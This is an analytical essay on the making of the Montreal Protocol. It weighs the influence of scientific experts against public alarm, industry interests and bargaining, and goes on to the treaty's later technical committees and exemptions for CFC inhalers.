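Haas based *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) on more than thirty-five interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and on files from UNEP and the State Department. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members he identified.

| Where they worked | Members |
|---|---|
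| UNEP | Mostafa Tolba, its executive director and a microbiologist; Peter Usher, a meteorologist |
| EPA | Lee Thomas, and staff in the air and international offices |
| State Department | John Negroponte, assistant secretary; Richard Benedick, his deputy and the chief American negotiator |
| NASA | Robert Watson and Richard Stolarski |
| Universities and institutes | Molina and Rowland; Ralph Cicerone (Michigan); Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy (Harvard); Paul Crutzen (Max Planck Institute for Chemistry); Joseph Farman (British Antarctic Survey) |

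Members of the expert network accepted Molina and Rowland's explanation of how CFCs deplete the ozone layer. They trusted computer models as a guide to future ozone loss, provided scientists checked the models against measurements and against each other. They thought it was better to act early than to wait for proof, and wanted international limits on CFCs.

Watson does not clearly meet the last part of Haas's definition, a shared policy aim. He said in the interview that he purposely took no position on regulation, because doing so would have been a conflict of interest for the chair of a neutral assessment. His restraint probably made the assessment more persuasive, but a researcher applying the definition strictly would have to show that he shared the policy aim in private.

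A bigger problem is that the list includes the officials who made the policy. Thomas ran the EPA, which would regulate CFCs, and Benedick led the American delegation. If both count as members, the community influenced the EPA and the State Department by definition. Haas openly describes it as a community of scientists and concerned policymakers, and says its methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments make decisions. But the claim that experts persuaded officials needs evidence that someone outside the group changed their mind.

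### Writing the American position

Benedick became chief negotiator in 1985, the year an earlier round of talks had ended in the Vienna Convention. The convention provided for research, monitoring and information exchange, but did not limit CFCs. Each side had proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban CFC spray cans. The European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity, which it had adopted in 1980 along with a 30 percent cut in spray-can use (1981). Its companies had spare capacity, so the ceiling would have let them produce more.

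In 1986, UNEP held a workshop for experts and officials in two parts, first in Rome and then in Leesburg, Virginia. Participants disagreed in Rome. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits Benedick with using the Leesburg meeting in September to help persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real and that they should accept an international agreement.

On 28 November the State Department approved a formal authority to negotiate, known as a Circular 175. It set three objectives:

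- an early freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals
- scheduled cuts over the long term, possibly as deep as 95 percent
- regular reviews of the science, after which governments could add or remove chemicals or change the schedule

The third objective made the other two easier to defend, because officials who doubted the forecasts could more readily accept a schedule that later evidence could loosen. It also gave scientists a permanent role in the treaty before governments had agreed on a single number.

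### The fight in the White House

By early 1987 officials elsewhere in the administration had realised how far the position went. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opponents, supported by the White House budget and science offices and the Commerce Department. In February Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which draws on declassified records. Another set of objections, now in the Reagan Library (2024), included a prediction that other countries were unlikely to join a protocol that year.

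In April some of these agencies wanted to accept the European Community's offer of a 20 percent cut. In *Negotiations to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Negroponte asked a senior colleague to telephone the agencies' heads and gave him arguments to use, hardly any of them about chemistry. The main one was that if the United States seemed to obstruct a treaty, Congress and the courts would impose controls on American companies alone. The EPA was under a court order to propose a decision on domestic rules, and senators had put stricter bills on hold only because the talks were making progress.

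The clearest case of persuasion involved the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose members are not on Haas's list. In *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the council's talking points for a meeting with Reagan, they admitted that they had started out sceptical and compared environmentalists to the boy who cried wolf. They had changed their minds after examining the data. They calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared to be worth its cost.

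This is good evidence that experts convinced people who were inclined to disagree with them. But the economists took their figures for cancer deaths from EPA projections that ran to 2165, so they tested only whether the policy made sense if the EPA's science was right.

In their calculations, the further 30 percent cut, which was the most fiercely disputed, accounted for only about 7 percent of the deaths prevented. The EPA's draft estimates were similar: a worldwide freeze would avert 1.8 million American deaths, and halving CFCs would avert 1.9 million. Thomas had another reason to want the deeper cut. Negroponte (1987) told his superiors in *Ozone Protection Negotiations* that Thomas thought a firm, almost automatic schedule would give companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes.

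George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote to the attorney general on 1 June that an agreement was within reach "largely on U.S. terms". Four days later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a prompt, automatic cut of at least half. The cabinet remained divided, and in June the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee handling the issue, sent Reagan a list of options. Only the EPA and the State Department wanted the additional 30 percent cut to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the treaty's members voted to stop it. Six other agencies wanted it to happen only if a majority voted for it, and three wanted it left off the schedule. Reagan chose the EPA and State Department's option.

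Nobody knows quite why Reagan agreed. On 18 June he wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers, but by 24 June he had initialled every option the two agencies favoured. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. The National Security Archive also credits the economists' analysis, and notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. The records support Haas to the extent that the winning options came from the two agencies where he places the experts. They don't show that the science persuaded Reagan, and the threats from Congress and the courts gave him a reason to agree even if he doubted it.

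### Comparing models for the delegates

Foreign delegates had their own reason for doubt. In February 1987 the Americans had given them an EPA analysis of how different controls would affect the ozone layer, but it came from one simplified model, and nobody could compare that model with others.

UNEP responded by inviting seven experts from Belgium, Norway, Britain and the United States to Würzburg, in West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Usher chaired the meeting and Watson took part. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) explains that the modellers ran the same control strategies through the simplified model and four others, and got broadly similar results. If most industrial countries froze emissions of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the rest of the world did little, ozone would fall by 6.1 to 10.2 percent by 2050. If every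 country froze emissions of five chemicals, including CFC-113 and the halons used in fire extinguishers, the loss would be under 2 percent.

The list of chemicals and the number of countries taking part therefore mattered more to the delegates than which model they believed. Use of the solvent CFC-113 was growing fast, and a treaty that ignored it would have left a large gap. At the next negotiating session, in Geneva later that month, governments moved towards covering more chemicals. The United States had already been asking for this, so the model comparison probably strengthened an existing argument.

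The experts warned that the models could produce similar results and still be wrong, because the modellers treated the chemistry in much the same way, and that nobody had adequately tested any model against the real atmosphere. The exercise was also not fully independent of the Americans, since the EPA had written the scenarios and supplied the growth rates. Some participants questioned the agency's estimates of CFC use in developing countries, which strongly affected the results.

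### Europe and the deadlock

Tolba, who had not taken part personally in the earlier rounds, called together a few heads of delegation in Geneva. They produced a draft with a freeze, a 20 percent cut and a possible further cut of 30 percent. Canada and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong.

The Community was divided. West Germany was moving towards eliminating CFCs, while Britain resisted deep cuts. The Community's positions were prepared by a committee of the previous, current and next holders of its six-month presidency. Britain had held the presidency in late 1986, so it sat on the committee until the end of June 1987. Haas notes that the committee could support stricter controls once Britain had left, though Britain could still block agreement among all the members because they decided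 by consensus. The rotation of the presidency, which the experts had no part in, helped their cause in the last months of the talks.

Britain changed its policy only after the treaty. The government's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group published reports in 1987 and 1988, a House of Lords committee examined the subject, and by late 1988 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a former chemist, was promising environmental action. In March 1989 the Community's twelve members agreed to eliminate CFCs. British officials had read the 1985 assessment, and a British team had discovered the ozone hole, so expertise at home had not been enough to change policy before 1987. Over the next two years, both the evidence and public interest in the environment grew much stronger, so it is hard to say what changed the government's mind.

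### What the treaty required

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. Its cuts fell between the two sides' opening positions.

| Proposal or decision | Limits on CFCs |
|---|---|
| American objectives, November 1986 | freeze, then cuts that might reach 95 percent |
| European Community's offer, April 1987 | 20 percent cut |
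| Geneva draft, April 1987 | freeze, 20 percent cut, possible further 30 percent |
| Reagan's instructions, June 1987 | freeze, then automatic cuts of 20 and 30 percent |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, 20 percent cut from mid-1993, 50 percent cut from mid-1998 |

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, but it required only a freeze on the halons, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their controls for ten years. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so a company could not escape the limits by moving its factory to one of those countries. From 1990, members had to reassess the controls at least every four years using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information.

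The limits applied to consumption as well as production. The State Department had defined consumption in its position paper of February 1987:

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, exported 30,000, imported 5,000 and destroyed 1,000. Its consumption was 100,000 − 30,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 74,000 tonnes, and it would have to cut this to 37,000 by the final stage. The exported gas counted towards the consumption of the country that bought it. From 1993 an exporter could no longer subtract sales to countries outside the treaty, so that gas counted towards its own consumption.

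Governments also weighted each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 counted as one, a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8 and a tonne of halon 1301 as ten. A country could therefore cut whichever CFCs were easiest to replace, as long as the weighted total fell far enough. The weights came from atmospheric chemistry, so negotiators could not have written this part of the treaty without the scientists.

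### What Haas credits to the experts and what to power

Haas claims only that the community "contributed to the timing and stringency of CFC regulations", not that scientists converted every government that signed. In his account, the most important effect was on the United States and on DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer. Once those two had changed their positions, even a country that doubted the science had to consider losing trade with members of the treaty, and a rival producer had to consider that DuPont might sell substitutes first.

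DuPont had atmospheric scientists, including Mack McFarland, its principal science adviser on CFCs. Haas reports that company scientists kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their firm's immediate economic needs. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986. In early 1987 the EPA convened a panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists from companies and universities in four countries. The panel concluded that the lack of a market was holding back substitutes more than any technical problem. DuPont expected to sell one replacement for two to four dollars a pound, while the CFC it would replace cost about 70 cents. Few customers would pay that unless governments restricted the cheaper gas, and the panel thought only worldwide rules would be enough. DuPont therefore also had a commercial motive for supporting limits, which Maxwell and Briscoe consider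 central in *There's money in the air*.

The experts' effect on the treaty's strictness is fairly well documented. The European Community had offered a 20 percent cut, and most American agencies would have made the further 30 percent conditional on a vote or left it out. The treaty required 50 percent because the EPA and the State Department insisted on an automatic second cut. The Senate wanted the same thing, so the experts inside those agencies were not solely responsible.

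The experts may have brought the Montreal Protocol forward by only a year or two, less than its reputation suggests. Within six months of the signing, scientists had largely settled the cause of the Antarctic hole and agreed that ozone was falling over much of the globe. Governments would probably have negotiated limits after that even if nobody had pushed them in 1986. But CFCs released during the delay would have stayed in the atmosphere for decades, and governments would have had to negotiate a treaty before they could tighten its limits, as they did in 1990.

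## Public alarm, industry and the ozone treaty: rival explanations

The Montreal Protocol is a case of experts prevailing without mass public concern only if most people were not very worried about ozone. In the United States, this was true in only some of the years before the treaty. Consumers there turned against CFC spray cans in the mid-1970s, and the ban that followed affected what the government and the chemical companies wanted a decade later. Some scholars also think that companies, negotiators or campaigners did more than scientists to bring the treaty about.

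### American concern in the 1970s

The ozone story reached general readers within four months of Molina and Rowland's article. Columbia University's *Case Studies in Earth & Environmental Science Journalism* lists an October 1974 Time article, "Death to Ozone", and others in Business Week and Newsweek over the next two years. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

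State politicians took up the issue quickly. In 1975 legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs, Oregon banned them in spray cans, and New York required warning labels, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount. Even Nevada's assembly held a hearing, where a witness pointed out that the state released about one-sixteenth of one percent of the world's aerosol gases, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). Legislators had little reason to spend time on a measure that would affect the atmosphere so little unless voters were asking about it.

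On 17 June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it had stopped using CFCs. The company's own flattering account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, reports that it bought full-page newspaper advertisements and planned to label its cans as free of gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer". The label would have been pointless if shoppers had not already heard about the problem. By the same account, propane and isobutane were cheaper than CFCs, and the company eventually saved millions of dollars.

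Other manufacturers followed. CFC emissions from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). That 41 percent fall came before federal agencies ordered the ban in March 1978. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the falling demand to consumer pressure. Consumers were probably not the only cause, since some companies may have switched because they wanted cheaper gases or expected a ban.

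Scientists contributed to the ban as well. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1976 that CFCs could eventually destroy up to 7 percent of the ozone layer. Time reported that the committee advised the government to wait up to two years for better evidence, because the delay would add at most a sixth of one percent to the loss. The government roughly followed this timetable. Spray cans were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up, because people could buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. They accounted for about 60 percent of American CFC emissions, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), one of the agencies that imposed the ban.

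Press coverage, state bills, advertising and sales all suggest that many Americans cared about ozone between 1975 and 1977. Maxwell and Briscoe cite no opinion poll from those years and no count of letters to Congress, so it is hard to say how many people cared, and their evidence can't show how ozone ranked against inflation or crime. Changing deodorants is also easy, so people who did it may not have cared much about ozone.

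### From the spray-can ban to the ozone hole

Public interest faded after the ban, perhaps because it seemed to have solved the problem. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites the United Nations' official history of the ozone issue, which found very few newspaper stories between 1977 and 1985 in the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The New York Times printed about 20 in 1982. Ten leading newspapers together printed fewer than that in every other year of the period.

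Scientific forecasts of ozone loss did not follow the trend in public interest. In 1979, as public interest was fading, the National Academy of Sciences still expected a loss of 11 to 16 percent. Pielke's *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* describes this as a decrease from the 1976 forecast of 15–18 percent, although *Time* had given the 1976 figure as up to 7 percent.

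| Years | Academy's latest forecast of ozone loss | Public attention in the United States | American policy on CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | up to 7 percent (Time) or 15 to 18 percent (Pielke) | high | ban on most spray cans |
| 1979–80 | 11 to 16 percent | fading | EPA proposes wider limits but does not adopt them |
| 1982–84 | 5 to 9 percent, then 2 to 4 percent | low | no new limits |
| 1986–87 | 2 to 4 percent (from 1984) | rising | pressure for a treaty |

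American policy followed public attention more closely than the forecasts. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its rules beyond spray cans, the Academy's forecast of 11 to 16 percent ozone loss supported it. DuPont helped organise a trade association, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont hardly needed to, because the public had lost interest. This counts against the idea that experts do best when few people are watching. Reagan's election is another possible explanation for the proposal's failure, since his administration had little sympathy for new regulation. The Vienna Convention, which governments also negotiated during these quiet years, set no limits on CFCs.

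Attention returned gradually after the discovery of the ozone hole. According to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, the New York Times was the first to use the word "hole" in public, in November 1985, and its article reflected the uncertainty about the cause. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and David Doniger of the NRDC warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look like a rubbish fire. Mazur dates prominent American coverage of ozone and other global hazards to 1987 to 1990, after a long period in which experts knew about them but the press paid little attention. The State Department had approved its negotiating objectives in November 1986, before coverage peaked.

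Pielke argues that the public was not an important force behind the treaty. His main evidence is an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about it. The poll shows that governments can act on a problem that few people put first. But it compared ozone only with other environmental problems, and somewhat under half of Americans could still mean tens of millions of worried people. The poll was also conducted after governments had signed the treaty, so news of the treaty may have affected the answers. An earlier version of the essay, on the website Dialogue Earth, concedes that the public opinion data are not comprehensive.

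Europeans heard less about ozone than Americans did. Grundmann (2002) reports in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* that the German press carried two reports on the subject in the weeks before the Montreal conference, while the New York Times alone carried eight. He quotes Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat at the talks, who thought the American delegation was using the media to raise public expectations and so press reluctant European governments. Early in 1987 American environmentalists in Britain obtained television interviews, press articles and questions in parliament. By April the British government was asking the State Department to restrain them.

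Grundmann concludes that rising public concern, which campaigning scientists helped to create, mattered much more than the shared scientific assessments. His newspaper count is weak evidence for this. He used newspapers because he thinks politicians pay more attention to them than to polls, but the count covers only a few weeks and measures what editors printed, not what the public thought. It also fits badly with events in West Germany, which was moving towards eliminating CFCs although its press hardly mentioned them.

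When governments negotiated the treaty, public concern about ozone was probably moderate in the United States and lower in most of Europe. The earlier alarm still mattered because it had led to the spray-can ban, which had changed the position of American chemical companies.

### What the chemical companies wanted

The ban continued to hurt American CFC producers long after most people had forgotten it. Maxwell and Briscoe report that they lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of it. It also left them with idle factories, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade. Their European rivals continued to sell CFCs for spray cans. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the American companies therefore wanted the same rules for all producers, and that this may explain why they began to accept international limits in 1986 while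 European producers still resisted.

Agreement was easier because just five companies (DuPont, Allied Chemical, Hoechst, ICI and Atochem), based in four countries, dominated world CFC production. A treaty that these five accepted would cover most of the world's supply. CFCs were also a small part of the price of a refrigerator or an air conditioner, so the manufacturers that used them had less reason to oppose higher CFC prices.

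Possible substitutes for CFCs had been identified but were not ready for commercial production. DuPont spent about 70 million dollars on research into them in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. By 1976 it had identified HFC-134a, later the main replacement in refrigeration. But DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because the alternatives were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1988 the industry still did not expect to produce HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, when the treaty's first cut was due.

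Falkner argues that this gave companies "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on the producers to tell them how quickly the world could do without CFCs. Most of his evidence comes from the years after 1987, but governments already depended on the producers before then. Once industry conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years, the case for ending CFC use became much stronger.

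DuPont's commercial motive does not explain why it changed its position when it did. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and American producers had been at a disadvantage since 1978, yet in 1980 DuPont was still fighting new rules. Two things were different in 1986. In June, Joe Steed, the environmental manager of its CFC division, and Mack McFarland, the atmospheric scientist, began a review using models and assumptions similar to those in the 1985 international assessment. They found that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. In September, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

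The review is good evidence for Haas's explanation, because it shows that the scientists' shared assessment affected a decision at DuPont, the largest producer. It doesn't show that the science was enough on its own. DuPont also expected higher profits from the substitutes, because fewer competitors could make them. Pielke adds that DuPont's original CFC patents were due to expire, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision.

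DuPont was not sure what its interests were. It expected to sell substitutes to electronics companies, which used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but many of them switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. European producers had much the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes, but they judged the situation differently and held out longer. Haas expects expert advice to change what people think they want under this kind of uncertainty.

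The commercial explanation also accounts poorly for how strict the treaty was. DuPont wanted to hold production at existing levels and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. Even when it supported the treaty, it said publicly that the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction. A treaty written by DuPont alone would probably have only frozen production.

### Litfin on framing uncertain science

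The political scientist Karen Litfin thinks that how research was interpreted mattered more than the agreement among experts that Haas describes. She found that many ozone scientists were reluctant to say what society should do about their results, according to *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, which reviews her work. Once they had published their findings, anyone could use them. She gives the main role to "knowledge brokers", intermediaries between scientists and policymakers who decide how to present the research.

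The figures that circulated in 1986 illustrate how much presentation could matter. An official who read the Academy's latest forecast would learn that ozone might eventually fall by 2 to 4 percent, which hardly sounded urgent. EPA officials emphasised a different quantity, the chlorine building up in the atmosphere. They said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop it from accumulating. The amount of a gas in the air is steady when

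yearly emissions = yearly removal

so a required cut of 85 percent implies that natural processes were removing only about 15 percent as much as people were releasing. The forecast and the chlorine calculation were compatible, but the second made waiting look much more dangerous.

In Litfin's account, the brokers also used gaps in the science to argue for precaution. If scientists could not explain the ozone hole, they could not rule out further surprises. Lee Thomas of the EPA said in 1986 that society could no longer risk experimenting with the world's atmosphere. The hole helped him make this case even though the EPA did not assume that CFCs had caused it.

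Litfin and Haas disagree largely about who belongs to the epistemic community. Haas includes Thomas, whom Litfin calls a knowledge broker. Litfin's account fits Robert Watson better, since he refused to take a position on regulation and left the policy conclusion to others. It also explains how governments could act while forecasts of ozone loss were falling and scientists still disagreed about the ozone hole.

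Her explanation fits acid rain less well. Officials could have made the same argument for precaution, but the Reagan administration asked for more research. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of her book, says she attributes persuasiveness to the available ways of describing a problem rather than to the speaker's institutional position. The acid rain case suggests that position mattered a good deal. The ozone brokers ran the EPA and led the American delegation, so they could write their interpretation into the government's instructions.

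### Dimitrov's comparison with deforestation

In *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation*, Radoslav Dimitrov (2003) asked which kind of knowledge governments need before they agree to a treaty. He distinguished between knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes, and its cross-border consequences, and compared ozone depletion with deforestation.

Governments have discussed deforestation for decades. At the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro they adopted only non-binding principles on forests, and later talks did not produce a treaty either. Dimitrov attributes this to governments' lack of reliable information about how forest loss in one country harms others. Local effects such as soil erosion give a government a reason to protect its own forests, but little reason to accept obligations to its neighbours or to pay for forests abroad.

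The ozone case was almost the reverse. In 1987 scientists were still unsure how much ozone had been lost and what caused the Antarctic hole, but they knew that CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them. A government could therefore expect other countries' CFCs to cause skin cancer among its own citizens. Dimitrov concludes that reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences is critical because governments use it to work out their interests, and that knowledge of a problem's extent and causes matters less.

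This helps to explain why the gaps in ozone science did not prevent a treaty. It also refines Haas's theory, since experts may be unable to bring about international cooperation if they agree only on the size or cause of a problem. But the two cases differ in many other ways. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, while millions of farmers, loggers and landowners clear forests. Governments also regard forests as national property. Forest talks might have failed for these reasons even if the evidence of cross-border harm had been excellent, and a comparison of two cases can't rule this out.

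### Sebenius on bargaining

James Sebenius (1992), a negotiation specialist, accepts that experts can matter but thinks Haas leaves out how they win. In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation*, he treats an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers whose members want the same policy from the start but are seldom powerful enough to impose it. They have to recruit enough others to form a winning coalition and keep their opponents from forming a blocking one.

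A simple condition shows how this works. A government that weighs only its own interests will join a treaty if

B − C > A

where B is the benefit it expects from the treaty, C is the cost of complying, and A is the value of its best alternative if it stays out. Experts mostly work on B, by convincing officials that the harm is real. Negotiators can reduce C or make A worse, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about the science.

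The Montreal negotiators used both methods. The ten-year delay reduced the cost for developing countries, and the weighted total let each government cut the CFCs that were easiest to replace. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty made staying out less attractive. Inside the United States, the threat of action by Congress and the courts had a similar effect.

The treaty also could not take effect until at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. Countries with more than a third of consumption could therefore have blocked it. The United States needed the support of the European Community or most of the other large users, because Canada and the Nordic countries were not enough. That is a good reason why the final cut lay between the American and European positions.

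Sebenius explains more about the agreement than Haas does. His approach is less helpful for predicting agreements, because an analyst can describe almost any signed treaty as the work of a winning coalition. It is also incomplete without an explanation of where the parties' aims came from. The American negotiators bargained hard for an automatic second cut because the EPA and the State Department wanted it, in large part because of expert advice.

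### Toke and Dunlop on environmental groups

David Toke (1999), in *Epistemic Communities and Environmental Groups*, argued that Haas credits scientists with work that environmental groups do. Scientists may discover a problem, but campaigners publicise it and make it politically damaging to ignore. Claire Dunlop replied in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000) that this criticism misjudges the concept's purpose. Haas's theory is about experts, and other theories can explain the role of pressure groups, which may still matter.

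Dunlop is right about the concept's purpose, but a study of one treaty still has to divide the credit. The NRDC has a strong claim to some of it. It petitioned for a spray-can ban in 1974, and the CPSC later granted the petition. Its lawsuit led to the court order on domestic rules, which helped push the Reagan administration towards a treaty. Its staff also helped stir up the British debate in 1987.

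But the campaigners depended on the scientists. The petition cited scientific evidence that gases from spray cans were damaging the ozone layer, and the Environmental Law Reporter's article about it included a forecast by Michael McElroy, one of the scientists on Haas's list. A group without such evidence could hardly have obtained a ban on a product that seemed harmless. The campaigners and the EPA asked for a complete phase-out within a decade, but the treaty required only a 50% cut.

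### Timing, content and agreement

These explanations conflict less if each is applied to a different part of the outcome. Public alarm and campaigning best explain the timing. The Academy's forecasts were lower in 1986 than in 1980, when the EPA had failed to extend its rules, so the forecasts alone can't explain why the United States acted. The hole, renewed public attention and the threat of domestic rules were new. Litfin's brokers also help explain the timing, because they gave officials a reason to act before scientists had explained the hole.

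The experts' influence is clearest in the treaty's content. A public worried about spray cans would not have asked for limits on halons or for chemicals to be weighted by their effect on ozone. Expert officials also pressed for the second cut, which DuPont did not want. Companies influenced the content too, because no government would have accepted a schedule that industry convincingly said it could not meet.

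Bargaining and the structure of the industry best explain why governments reached an agreement at all. Knowledge of cross-border harm gave them a reason to negotiate, as Dimitrov argues, but they had much of that knowledge in 1985 and agreed only to the Vienna Convention. By 1987 the largest producer had accepted limits, and countries that stayed out faced losing trade.

The ozone treaty is therefore weak evidence that experts can change policy while the public ignores an issue. American experts failed to extend the CFC rules when public attention was low, and succeeded after it began to recover. The treaty is better evidence that experts who hold government posts can make a policy stricter and more precise than public pressure or commercial interest would have.

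## The ozone treaty after 1987: technical committees and fading attention

After 1987, experts depended less on public attention than they had in 1980, because the Montreal Protocol required governments to keep consulting them whether or not ozone was in the news.

Prominent American coverage lasted until about 1990, but governments kept tightening the controls long afterward. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 November 2012* (2012) lists the main steps. In 1990 governments added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the controls. In 1992 they added methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, and HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone than CFCs. In 2007 they moved up the phase-out of HCFCs. Industrial countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

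The early steps are poor evidence of quiet influence, because politicians were still alarmed. In 1992 the United States Senate voted 96 to 0 to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals as fast as possible, after warnings that a hole might open over the Arctic. The later steps are a better test, though a legal rule made them easier. Governments must ratify an amendment that adds a chemical, but a faster schedule for a chemical already listed takes effect automatically, so experts had to convince delegates but not parliaments.

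### Who sits on the committees

The experts who judge substitutes belong to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, written by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, lists five committees: foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration. The panel and its committees each have about 20 members. Governments nominate the panel's members, and each committee's two co-chairs appoint its other members.

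The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* bars current government representatives from serving on the panel. Members serve as individuals, take no instructions from their employers and may not recommend policy. They work by consensus but must report minority views. They must also declare relevant jobs, shares and patents every year, and colleagues can exclude them from a subject if they have a conflict of interest.

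Employees of affected companies can serve on the treaty's technical committees. Gareau (2010) reports in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that CFC producers could not join the main panel, but people from industry made up most of the committees that dealt with CFCs. They were often the only people who knew whether a foam would still insulate or a circuit board would still work without CFCs. An engineer from a refrigerator company didn't necessarily want CFCs banned, so the committees fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community only loosely. They are a clearer example of what he calls institutionalisation.

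The committees examine one use of a chemical at a time. They ask whether people can do without the chemical in that use, not just whether another chemical has the same properties. Halons, which were used in fire extinguishers, are an example. The first halon committee found no perfect substitute, could not agree on a complete phase-out and proposed a 60 percent cut. But very little of the halon that people bought was ever used on a fire. Users could avoid unnecessary releases and draw on large existing stocks, so industrial countries stopped production by 1994, before companies had fully commercialised the alternatives. Gareau takes this as evidence that efficiency, rather than science, drove the phase-out. That is fair with respect to atmospheric science, but the phase-out also required knowledge of how people used halons.

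After a chemical is banned, a government can ask for an exemption. The treaty's members adopted a test for judging these requests in 1992, covering CFCs and most other chemicals, and a looser one for methyl bromide in 1997.

| | Essential use (CFCs and most others) | Critical use (methyl bromide) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the use matters | it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | going without would cause a significant market disruption |
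| Alternatives | no feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment | no such alternative is available to the user and suits the crop and circumstances |

### How an inhaler exemption became a rule

The largest essential use was in metered-dose inhalers, the pressurised cans that deliver asthma medicine. In the late 1990s manufacturers put about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year into some 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998).

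By 2012 only China and Russia still wanted new CFCs for inhalers for the following year. Governments have to apply by 31 January, and the medical committee then assesses the requests. It looked at which CFC-free inhalers were available and affordable to patients in each country. It concluded that satisfactory alternatives existed everywhere except China, and that Russia should meet any growth in demand with imports.

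Delegates discussed the requests in Bangkok in July. UNEP's *Draft decision on essential-use nominations for controlled substances for 2013* (2012), which China and Russia submitted themselves, would exempt both countries. It would allow Russia 212 tonnes and left two possible figures for China, 395.82 and 386.82 tonnes.

The remaining dispute was over inhalers for traditional Chinese medicine. When the members met in Geneva that November, the experts reported that nobody had shown these inhalers to treat asthma better with CFCs than without them, and suggested that China use CFCs it already had. *MOP 24* (Benson, Lenhart and colleagues, 2012) records China's reply that the committee had not properly considered how traditional medicine differs from conventional medicine, and that a refusal would harm companies and communities. A small group of delegates met separately to negotiate.

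The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/3* records final amounts of 212 tonnes for Russia and 388.82 for China, the latter two tonnes above the lower figure in the draft. It also required China to explain in any further request why remote areas had no alternatives. The extra two tonnes look like a small political concession added to a number the experts had largely settled.

The members' decision only permits a country to make or import a set amount of the chemical, so the government still has to allocate that amount under its own law. In the United States, the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) allocated 1,820.48 tonnes for inhalers in 2005.

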